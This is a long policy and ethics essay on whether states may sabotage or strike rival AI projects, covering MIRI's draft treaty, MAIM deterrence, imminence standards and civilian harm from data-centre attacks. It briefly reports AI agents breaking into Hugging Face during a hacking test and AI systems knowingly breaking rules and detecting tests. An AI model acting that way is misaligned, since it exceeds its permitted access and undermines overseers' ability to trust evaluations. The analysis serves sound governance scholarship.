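### Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty

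MIRI's technical governance team turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

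These limits are strict. By the team's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow for a new model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because methods keep improving, so the same amount of computing produces more capable models.

Most of the treaty concerns inspections, chip tracking and restrictions on research, but Article XII, "Protective Actions", permits force. A member may act if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. Its actions must be necessary and proportionate. Force is a last resort, so except in an emergency the member must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions and diplomatic protests. If those fail, it may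 use measures including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on the facilities involved.

Article XII also limits how a member acts. The member has to reduce harm to civilians and essential services where it can, and it may not use the threat of superintelligence as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. As soon as it can, it must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must then stop when the other side meets those conditions. Other members may not retaliate against an action that follows these rules, or treat it as aggression. A council led by the United States and China would review each action afterwards.

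Most of these terms will be familiar to just war theorists. The draft covers necessity, proportionality and right intention, and the public statement gives the target a way to end the attack. Readers who know MIRI's position only from the line about airstrikes may be surprised that this proposal is far more careful than the one in TIME.

Article XII also applies to states that never signed, which is the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues want this because they estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer might catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. If they are right, the ban has to cover every country. But that doesn't show that a country that never agreed to the ban does anything wrong by ignoring it. A member that cheats is in a worse moral position, rather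 like Iraq in McMahan's ceasefire example.

A similar problem arises in law, because a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them, and where a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. Article XII could therefore stop members from punishing one another for an attack on a Brazilian data centre, but it could not make the attack lawful if Brazil had stayed out. But with the United States and China on the same side, the coalition might well get the Security Council to authorise force against a third country, provided that Britain, France and Russia did not use their vetoes.

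### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MIRI's treaty needs the United States and China to cooperate. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, assumes they will not. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state which makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it. They call this standoff MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

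Part of the proposal is a forecast that powerful states will threaten rivals' frontier AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argue that rivals would fear domination, because a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists might quickly invent weapons that overcame their nuclear deterrents. Even the state's allies would fear that it might lose control of its AI. Frontier AI projects are also fairly easy to damage, because they depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are difficult to put underground, and because most AI companies have weak security.

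The rest is advice on making these threats less dangerous. States would agree on a ladder of escalation, a sequence of increasingly severe responses that everyone understands in advance. It would begin with spying and covert interference with a training run, then rise through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. States would also talk regularly about what they would not tolerate, let others inspect their projects, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

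Hendrycks and Khoja suggest using an "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, each generation designing the next. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. Their worry is sensible, because the process would widen a small lead and be very hard for people to supervise. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss "AGI" as a threshold too empty to guide anyone's behaviour.

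David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI treaty, objected that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that with inspections in place states could agree on an earlier trigger. They also think a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. This shows that a vague threat can deter an obviously hostile act, but it is less clear that one can deter research, which laboratories do every day and which becomes dangerous only gradually.

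Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND called MAIM's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state trying to dominate everyone else is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. The moral case for MAIM depends on whether a bid for AI dominance is a form of aggression, because MAIM has nothing like Article XII's list of conditions. It does not set a standard of proof or require an outside body to approve or review an attack.

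### What the CNAS report recommends

Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS, published on 27 August 2026, reached the public mostly through headlines about bombing. One of the blunter headlines was *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026), on the technology site TechRadar. The article presents bombing as Stokes's own advice.

The report's summary is much milder and doesn't mention strikes. CNAS lists nine recommendations, and only the exercise concerns intervention. Governments run such exercises partly to find out which options are bad. The summary also recommends talks with China about AGI and a better system for tracking the inputs to AI development and the performance of the best models.

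The headlines had some basis, however. Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that data centres can be "bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes wants the United States to consider strikes if China makes a surprise breakthrough and is about to reach AGI first, or has already done so. At an online event the following week, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. So he wants the government to prepare for possible strikes, but he isn't telling it to carry them out.

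He also describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French news article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He warns that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. CNAS's summary adds that the race to AGI could raise the risk of military conflict or disaster in several ways, and it includes large-scale loss of control among AGI's possible effects on the balance of power.

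Some of Stokes's other conclusions weaken the case for an attack. He does not think that building AGI would automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. AGI might also arrive gradually, without any moment that an outsider could observe. And although AGI is becoming more important in Chinese policy, he doubts that it guides China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. If all this is right, an attack to stop China from reaching AGI would start a dangerous confrontation over an event that might be hard to detect and might not give China much of an advantage. Stokes can reasonably answer that it is better to find this out in an exercise than during a crisis.

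### Would an attack work?

A war or strike is hard to justify without a reasonable prospect of success, and success means something different in each of these proposals. If the United States wanted only to reach AGI before China, a delay of a few months might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to stop superintelligence until people learned how to build it safely, which could take decades. Hendrycks and Khoja fall in between, since they hope MAIM will hold off a dangerous race for some years while states arrange something more stable.

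Critics of MAIM accept that data centres can be damaged, but doubt that sabotage could cause a lasting delay to an AI project. Iran's drone attacks on three Amazon sites in March 2026 damaged the buildings, cut power and set off fire-suppression systems whose water did further harm, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Brookings adds that such sites are expensive to hide.

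Their first reason is that the targets are scattered. Iraq and Syria each had one important reactor, while a leading AI power has many large data centres and can move work among them. Copies of a partly trained model may be stored elsewhere. To do more than interrupt a single training run, an attacker would have to hit many sites on the territory of a major power.

The second is how quickly a rich country could rebuild. Suppose it doubles its stock of AI chips every year, and an attack destroys nine-tenths of them without affecting its supply of new ones. A year later it would have 1.1 times its original stock instead of double, putting it about ten months behind schedule. After another year, the delay would shrink to between four and five months, because the lost chips would be a smaller share of all those it had bought since the attack.

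This example leaves out things that could lengthen the delay, such as the need to replace buildings and power supplies as well as chips, and the loss of results from interrupted experiments. But it also leaves out the most obvious response, which is to move chips from less important users to the leading project. An attack on the largest data centres might persuade a government to do that, and the project could end up with more of the country's computing power than before. Researchers would also still know what they had learned. To get a longer delay, the attacker would have to fight a war, in which it kept destroying new facilities or attacked the industries that supply them.

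Using force against a rival's AI projects is more dangerous when the rival has nuclear weapons. The reactors and enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed were all in countries without them, but the United States, China and Russia are all nuclear powers. A government that bombed dozens of sites in one of these three countries could not be sure that the victim would see the attack as limited. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, said that striking Chinese data centres because of how China might use them in future "would be the height of recklessness". Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but Stuxnet suggests that it is also less effective.

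MAIM is supposed to work by deterrence, so a rival has to believe that the attack would come and would hurt. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that governments will grasp the danger of superintelligence early enough to take such drastic steps. They also doubt that one country could get a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. A government that shares this second doubt has little reason to risk a nuclear war over a data centre, and its rival will know this, which makes the threat less credible.

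Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question whether the threat of attack would make a state give up its AI project, even if everyone believed the threat. The state would lose the project whether it gave it up or went ahead and was attacked.

The threat would work only if it made going ahead worse for the state than giving up. Let *V* be the value of a finished system to the state building it, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* any further cost that an attack imposes on the state. The expected value of going ahead is (1 − *s*)*V* − *sC*, and the value of giving up is zero. If *C* is zero, going ahead is better unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, *C* has to be more than one-ninth of *V* to deter the project. If it succeeds only half the time, *C* has to be more than *V*, which would be very high for a state that expects to dominate the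 world.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that ignored the threat would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked. They add that rivals could tie the worst threats to the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, to push developers towards safer ones. A state that kept going after repeated warnings would at least have revealed its intentions. In terms of the algebra, Hendrycks and Khoja are raising *C* and lowering *V*. They also want to offer a verified agreement in which the rivals stop too, so that giving up is worth more than nothing.

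The offer of an agreement probably matters more here than the sabotage. A state that could trust its rivals to stop would give up much less if it stopped too, and the threat of sabotage would only have to discourage cheating. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this, although they would negotiate the agreement first and keep force in reserve.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think their critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so the victim has to know who attacked it and be able to hit back. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project before it is finished, and the risk of sabotage can discourage the project even if nobody learns who was responsible. They are right that this difference answers some objections, including one from Wildeford and Delaney about identifying the attacker. But it also makes the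 effectiveness of sabotage more important, because MAIM relies on stopping the project rather than punishing its owner.

In September 2025 they drew a comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison looks less encouraging after the war of 2026. Two bombing campaigns left inspectors unable to find Iran's uranium, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons and far fewer resources than China.

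Force is most likely to succeed against a small project in a country that has no nuclear weapons and cannot replace its chips. Such cases might arise under Article XII, because a coalition that included the United States and China could cut off the supply of new chips before anyone considered an attack. Force is much less likely to succeed between the United States and China, the conflict that most concerns Stokes and the advocates of MAIM. Covert sabotage might still gain one of them a few months. That could be enough for a government that only wanted to finish first, but it would do little for one that feared losing control of AI, unless it had a plan for using the time.

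Mueller has since helped develop an alternative that involves no attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that a country make itself resilient enough to withstand a rival's AGI, instead of racing to build its own or trying to restrict everyone's progress. If such resilience is achievable, it counts against the claim that force is a last resort.

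| Proposal | Trigger | Measures | Limits | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A country outside the ban builds a forbidden computing cluster | Airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war | States act to enforce a worldwide ban that also binds them | Superhuman AI would probably kill everyone |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A country defies the ban and refuses to stop | Diplomacy, then sabotage or conventional strikes | Warnings come before force | The same |
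| MAIM, 2025 | A bid for AI dominance, especially fully automated AI research | Spying, covert sabotage, cyberattacks, then physical attacks | An agreed ladder of escalation, with talks and inspections | Self-defence against domination or loss of control |
| Article XII, 2025 | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, by members or anyone else | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military attacks | Last resort, necessity, proportionality, a public statement and a duty to stop | Preventing extinction, which requires a halt everywhere |
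| Stokes, 2026 | China is close to AGI, or reaches it first | An exercise to examine the options, which include sabotage and strikes | No fixed conditions, but a warning that strikes are the option likeliest to cause war | Protecting the United States' position against China |

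## Can an AI still in development be an imminent threat?

Yudkowsky, Stokes and the advocates of MAIM all consider attacking an AI project before anyone has used it to do harm. They could call such an attack self-defence only if a system still in development can be an imminent threat, and standards of imminence differ greatly on whether it can.

### A nine-month hypothetical

Suppose a rival country is training a large AI model. Training ends at the start of month 6. The model then takes over AI research, with each version designing a better one, and progress speeds up through month 8. In month 9, copies are running at so many protected sites that no outsider can stop the project, and the system can for the first time do another country serious military harm. A neighbouring government knows all this for certain and could disable the project at any time until the end of month 8.

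The answer depends largely on what the rival's leaders intend, so the table covers two versions. In one, they have not decided how to use the system. In the other, they have firmly decided to attack in month 10, and the neighbour has excellent evidence of this.

| Standard | When it permits force if the leaders are undecided | When it permits force if they are committed to attacking |
|---|---|---|
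| Article 51, read strictly | Never, unless an attack begins | Month 10, once the attack begins |
| Caroline test, read literally | Never | Month 10, just before the attack |
| Walzer's conditions | Never | Months 6 to 8 |
| US strategy of 2002 | Any month, if the rival counts as a dangerous adversary | Any month |
| Bethlehem's principles | Probably never | Month 8 |
| Last-window test, if the rival must already be able to attack | Never | Never in time to stop the project |
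| Last-window test, if it need only be able to attack soon | Never | Month 8 |
| Vergara's certainty account | Never | Any month |

The Caroline test depends on how soon the attack will come, while the last-window test depends on how soon the last chance to prevent it will pass. These two dates are usually close together when an army masses on a border, because the defender can still strike it there until it moves. In this case, the last chance comes at least a month before the attack. A neighbour that has watched the project since month 1 also can't claim that it had no moment for deliberation. Walzer's conditions rule out action in the first five months because the project stays equally easy to stop during that time, so waiting does little harm. Vergara considers only how certain the attack is, not its timing.

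Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) describes how the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who defends the test, relaxed its requirement that the enemy be capable of attacking. Writing about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Schmitt required that the enemy be able to attack, that it have decided to attack, and that the defender have to act now or lose its chance. In the hypothetical, these conditions are never all true at once, because the rival becomes able to attack just as the chance to stop it disappears. When Israel attacked Iran in 2025, nobody claimed that Iran could yet use nuclear weapons, and Schmitt accepted a likely "near-term" capability instead. With that change, the test permits an attack in month 8. But the blog post questions whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and how likely the capability has to be, and the test specifies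 neither.

By the post's count, at most four states have claimed a right to act because the chance to stop an attack is about to pass: the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel. The 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement have rejected any widening of Article 51. Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* finds more support among commentators for acting on clear evidence of an attack in the "reasonably proximate future". Two months might be near enough, so a neighbour facing leaders committed to attacking would at least have an argument. It would not have that argument if the leaders were undecided, because there would be no planned attack to find evidence of.

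Hendrycks and Khoja would act sooner, when fully automated AI research begins. That happens in month 6, whatever the leaders intend. They expect powerful countries to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". Only the 2002 US National Security Strategy uses "imminent" as loosely.

### Does building the system show an intent to injure?

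A government that fears domination has to say what attack it expects. Völkerrechtsblog's *Israel's Rising Lion* (2025) begins with this question in the Iranian case and answers it easily, since a nuclear strike on Israel would plainly be an armed attack. The answer is less obvious for AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts think AGI could give a state: military and cyber power that others could not resist, defences that would stop a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Only using the first would clearly be an armed attack. A country could come to dominate its neighbours through economic growth alone, without doing anything that Article 51 covers.

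Even if the neighbour expects an armed attack, the training run is weak evidence of one, because a country that was only frightened would build the same system. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine a United States that estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cared only about its own survival would build the system, even if it had no wish to harm China.

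Suppose the neighbour initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival wants to dominate it. Suppose also that a rival with that aim would build the system 90 per cent of the time, and a frightened one would build it 80 per cent of the time. The neighbour then learns little from discovering the project, because the chance that the rival is hostile rises only to about 22 per cent.

Leaders' statements might be further evidence of hostile intent. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If an ambitious project and some warlike talk were enough to show hostile intent, China would currently have a better case for attacking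 American data centres than the United States would have for attacking Chinese ones. Few of the Americans who favour preparing for strikes would accept that, so Walzer's refusal to count boastful speeches looks sensible.

A rival's response to warnings is better evidence of its intentions. If the rival heavily protected its project and refused inspections and talks, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as ample confirmation of "belligerent intentions". But Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own AI facilities so that nobody is tempted to attack them. A peaceful country warned of sabotage would be foolish not to do some of this. Refusing inspections would be harder to explain, though governments have ordinary reasons for keeping foreigners out of sensitive sites.

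The rival's leaders may also have no aggressive intention to discover yet. In what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, officials leave office, and those who stay may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. The leaders might therefore be sincere about their peaceful aims in month 7 and dangerous a year later. That possibility is a good reason to fear them, but it makes them more like McMahan's five-year-old boy than like the enemy with the diary. If the neighbour attacks in month 7, it attacks people for a decision they have not made.

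Building a powerful AI does not show an intent to injure, any more than building a large economy does. Orders to plan an attack with it would be much stronger evidence. A refusal to stop when everyone else had verifiably stopped would be too, because fear of falling behind could no longer explain the project.

### When nobody intends any harm

Suppose the neighbour trusts the rival's leaders completely but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they will lose control of the system in month 9. Most of the standards in the table would never permit the neighbour to attack, because they require an attack or a decision to make one. Even the more flexible reading of imminence in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* relies on factors such as the gravity of "the threatened attack", and in this case no one is threatening an attack.

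The rival's AI might well harm outsiders before anyone released it. Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One could reply, then, that the AI is the attacker, but the neighbour in month 7 has no evidence that the system has chosen to attack anyone. It may never make such a choice if it harms people as a by-product of some other goal.

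A test based on hostile intent is the wrong one for accidents. The law can instead treat them under the plea of necessity, which does not require hostile intent. It allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Lawyers now treat Britain's response to the *Torrey Canyon* as a classic example. After the tanker ran aground in international waters off Cornwall in March 1967, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil before it reached the coast. But lawyers generally deny that the plea can excuse aggression, and a working data centre on a foreign country's soil is very different from an abandoned wreck at sea.

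The moral position is more favourable to the neighbour. McMahan holds that people can become liable by being responsible for an unjust threat, and someone can be responsible for a danger without wanting the harm to happen. Someone who stores explosives in a block of flats has no grounds for complaint if other residents break in to remove them, at least if he knew the risk and ignored their warnings. On this view, the neighbour should ask how likely a disaster is and whether the rival's leaders knowingly took the risk. Leaders who honestly and reasonably concluded that their system was safe would be much less responsible than leaders who saw warning signs and carried on.

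The likelihood of disaster is hard to estimate. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite more recent evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules and can often tell when someone is testing them. That evidence makes the worry more serious, but it falls well short of the near-certainty that Vergara requires. A 30 per cent chance of catastrophe would be an excellent reason to demand that the rival stop, but whether it could justify force depends more on proportionality than on imminence.

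Persuasion is more likely to work on a rival developing dangerous AI than on an aggressor, because the rival's own leaders would be among the victims and so have a reason to heed warnings. Scher and colleagues still want force to be available, partly because some governments might wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. They are right that good evidence doesn't always persuade people, but a state considering force should have to show that it tried persuasion first.

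Governments will often fear both that the owners of an AI project plan an attack and that they will lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could give a decisive military advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. A government could easily mistake evidence of one danger for evidence of the other, for example by treating signs that a system is hard to control as signs that its owners plan an attack, or by treating a hostile speech by the owners as a sign that the system is hard to control.

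### Who is the aggressor?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called MAIM coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance is coercive too, and "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage self-defence. Both sides could be right about the coercion, but that would not establish who is in the wrong, because coercion can be justified, as when police officers arrest people.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue partly that the saboteur is trying to maintain "some balance of power". Walzer rejected European rulers' version of that argument because a country wrongs nobody by growing stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja can reasonably answer that superintelligence might do more than change the balance. A weaker country can usually still defend itself against a stronger one, but a country whose nuclear deterrent had stopped working could not. Deliberately making a country defenceless is closer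 to attacking it than merely becoming stronger is.

Outsiders can see only a company training a model, which is a problem because AI is also a civilian technology. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated, which makes arms control exceptionally difficult. The editors add that the two uses are often functionally identical. The same model could help a general find submarines and a hospital read scans.

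Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most leading AI companies plan to have AI take over AI research, which adds to the difficulty. The companies have a commercial reason for this, since it would give them better products sooner. If starting to automate AI research is an act of war, American companies are planning acts of war as part of their ordinary business, and China would be entitled to sabotage them in self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja might accept this, since MAIM is meant to apply to everyone. But then the fact that a project counts as aggressive is little evidence that the people running it are doing anything wrong.

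Katzke and Futerman disagree with Vaynman and Volpe about how much AI's military and civilian uses overlap. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That could be true of a secret government programme with its own data centres, but it poorly describes today's frontier companies, which sell versions of the models they are trying to improve.

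Civilian uses don't make a project immune either. Iraq's reactor at Osirak was officially civilian, and a country that used an AI to disable its neighbour's defences would be the aggressor even if the same AI also read medical scans. But when a country is only training a model, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr have the stronger argument, because the saboteur is the first to damage anything and the supposed aggressor has done what many companies do every day. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as governments understand the danger. They may be right, but a government cannot treat its rival as an aggressor today under a norm it hopes other countries will adopt later.

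### Could states agree on a line?

The hypothetical includes a month in which AI takes over research, but a real project would be much less tidy. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps", with rapid progress in some fields and slow progress in others, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. Delaney argues that a country that reached superintelligence a week before its rival would not automatically dominate it, because dominance depends on the size of the gap between them.

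The objection also applies to Hendrycks and Khoja's trigger of fully autonomous research. A laboratory might have AI do 60 per cent of its research in January, 80 per cent in March and 95 per cent in June, while a human manager approves each experiment with a click. It is not clear when the research became fully autonomous. If the click counts as human involvement, the laboratory can avoid the trigger indefinitely by keeping a person in the approval role.

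They reply that deterrence can work with vague lines, just as the law can work with a vague requirement to behave reasonably. But a court decides what was reasonable, usually after hearing both sides, and no court could settle such a dispute between the United States and China before an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by contrast, treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of successful deterrence.

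States could draw an artificial line by agreement, as Scher and colleagues propose to do with a limit on computing power. Nothing special happens to a model at 10²⁴ operations, but the line is useful because everyone knows where it is and inspectors can check it. Crossing it would also reveal more about a rival's intent than building a model does. Walzer likewise allows that a military build-up may count against a country if it breaks an agreed limit. In the earlier example, the neighbour put the chance of a hostile rival at 20 per cent. Suppose that under a verified halt a hostile rival would cheat six times in ten, and a frightened one only once in twenty because its competitors have stopped too. Catching the rival cheating would then raise the chance that it was hostile to 75 per cent.

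This works only for lines the rival has accepted. If I announce that I will shoot anyone who crosses the road, my neighbour does not become an aggressor by crossing it. A one-sided warning may deter a rival, but it does not create an obligation to obey. Even a breach of an accepted limit does not show that an attack is close, so the strict reading of Article 51 and the literal Caroline test would still forbid force.

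### How short might the window be?

Rendall and colleagues think AI is arguably already in the early stages of speeding up its own development, because coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. This is still AI-assisted research, and we can only forecast how long full automation would take to produce superintelligence. The forecasts that Abecassis and Hendrycks and Khoja give range from days to years.

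In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI experts saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if nobody slows AI down.

In the hypothetical, AI-driven research runs for three months before the window closes. If it goes three times as fast as the neighbour's research, the rival does nine months of work while the neighbour does three, extending its lead by six months. If it goes ten times as fast, the lead grows by 27 months. The United States and China are probably only months apart now, so a six-month gain would be worrying and a 27-month gain might be decisive.

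But research is only part of what makes a country dangerous. Mazarr points out that people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products, and Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces. If research speeds up quickly but weapons still take years, the last chance to stop a project could pass long before its owner could attack anyone. The neighbour's position would then resemble Echoa's in Vergara's example of an attack ten years away, but the neighbour would have far less than Echoa's 95 per cent confidence that the attack would come.

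A slower pace would give the neighbour more time to judge the threat, but also to catch up, and by Katzke and Futerman's argument nobody would then gain a decisive advantage. The case for force is therefore strongest when the window is short, but three months is very little time to negotiate, impose trade restrictions and see whether they work. A government that wanted to use force only as a last resort would have to start these measures before month 6, while the project was still an ordinary training run.

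## Who would be harmed, and could the harm be proportionate?

Suppose the neighbour in the nine-month hypothetical started talks and trade restrictions in time, but they failed, and it is now month 8. Before attacking, the neighbour has to ask whom the attack would hurt. Ministers and company directors ordered the project, and a couple of thousand engineers are building it. A few hundred electricians, guards and cleaners work at the data centre, and millions of people use the company's services.

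### Who would be liable?

In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, McMahan (2011) lists the factors that determine how liable people are for their part in an unjust threat: how large and how probable the harm is, how much they contribute to it, whether they could foresee it, what excuses they have, whether others are more responsible, and how far harming them would reduce the danger. Someone whose death would not help to avert the threat cannot be liable to be killed, however culpable they are.

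Leaders are the people most clearly liable to be harmed. A minister who orders a race after advisers put the chance of losing control at 30 per cent is reckless on an enormous scale. Company directors could not easily plead ignorance either, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But killing leaders would probably just bring in successors who carried on, so they seem liable to have their data centre destroyed but not to be killed.

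Liability is harder to judge for engineers who know the risk. If 2,000 of them together raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point, they cause 80 million expected deaths, or 40,000 each. Very few soldiers endanger so many people. But the figure per engineer is misleading, because the company could replace almost any one of them and the risk would hardly change. Killing even an irreplaceable researcher would be unnecessary if disabling the machines would be enough. Some engineers may also have joined to make the system safer, reasonably believing that the project would go ahead without them. McMahan thinks people are not liable for acts they are morally justified in doing, so these engineers might not be liable to any harm.

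Some engineers have never thought about extinction, or have thought about it and honestly concluded that the system they are building is safe. Philosophers call someone an innocent threat if they endanger others without being responsible for the danger, like a man the wind has blown off a cliff towards you. These engineers are not quite like the falling man, because they chose their work and could have read the warnings.

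The engineers are closer to another of McMahan's examples, a man who permissibly did something with a tiny risk of endangering others. Through bad luck, he will now kill someone unless that person kills him first. McMahan thinks he is liable to be killed, since one of the two must die and he is slightly more responsible for that. This verdict depends on the death being unavoidable and on nobody else being able to bear the harm. In month 8, however, the disaster may never happen, the engineers' bosses are much more responsible, and the neighbour can attack the machines instead.

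Tadros goes further in *Duty and Liability* and argues that people can be liable to some harm without being responsible for anything. If a child is drowning in a pond and only you can save her, he thinks you must do so even if you would lose a finger, though perhaps not if you would lose a foot. If you refuse, a bystander may push you into the pond so that the child can climb out over you. Tadros thinks the bystander may do this even if you are unconscious and so never refused, because you are liable to any loss that you would have had an enforceable duty to accept.

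Developers who discovered that their system might well kill everyone would have a duty to switch it off, whatever the loss to the company. If Tadros is right, others may impose that loss on developers who have not noticed the danger. This is a good argument for destroying an innocent developer's machines, but a much weaker one for killing the developer. With billions of lives at stake, however, the duty may require sacrifices much greater than the loss of a finger.

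The electricians, cleaners and users are not liable on McMahan's account. He says much the same about civilians who pay taxes to a state fighting an unjust war. Each contributes almost nothing to the war, and the money also pays for many good things. The same is true of a monthly chatbot subscription. A grave enough reason could still override these people's rights, as Tadros thinks it can for civilians killed when an army fighting a just war bombs a munitions plant.

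McMahan distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm can be done to people who may be liable, and wide proportionality limits how much can be done to everyone else. Company directors are rarely in a data centre, so bombing one would mostly kill technicians and guards, and wide proportionality is usually the one that matters.

### What happened to Yandex's customers

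On 8 October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a data centre at Sasovo belonging to Yandex, which supplies much of Russia's search, maps, email, taxis and cloud computing. Within days they had hit two more, at Kaluga and Vladimir. *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026) says Ukraine was responding to Russian attacks on its own data centres. The two countries had already been at war for years, so the strikes were not preventive, but they are good evidence of what civilians lose when data centres are attacked.

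The first strike caused no reported injuries (Antoniuk, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, 2026). The effects on people far from the building were much larger. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes failures of payment services, news sites, St Petersburg airport's website and glucose monitors worn by people with diabetes. One user who kept all their money with Yandex said they had none for food. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or meals.

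*Data centre warfare* (Digital Economic Security Lab, 2026) reports that Yandex provides cloud hosting for more than 50,000 businesses, and cites a Russian newspaper's estimate that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. The lab also found that in Tajikistan, which was not at war with anyone, roughly 11 per cent of public bodies' internet domains appeared to use Yandex for email in 2025.

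Ukraine hit the data centres that housed the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models. By mid-October Yandex had not said whether the supercomputers were damaged, so nobody outside the company knows how much the strikes set back Russian AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts that they will slow Russia's AI work, because sanctions make the chips hard to replace, but will have very little effect on the global AI race.

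The effects on civilians depend on what a site hosts. On 14 October Ukraine struck a data centre at Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, where an even larger supercomputer was due to start operating in 2027. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that Sberbank said all its services were running normally. The site is close to a nuclear power station, which was not damaged.

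A data centre built only for training might therefore be a less harmful target than Yandex's. But if the rival then moved the project onto chips that had been serving hospitals and banks, their patients and customers would lose services even if every bomb hit the right building. Klonowska and Schmitt point out in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that where a country puts its data centres in peacetime, and how it protects them, may determine the danger to civilians in a war.

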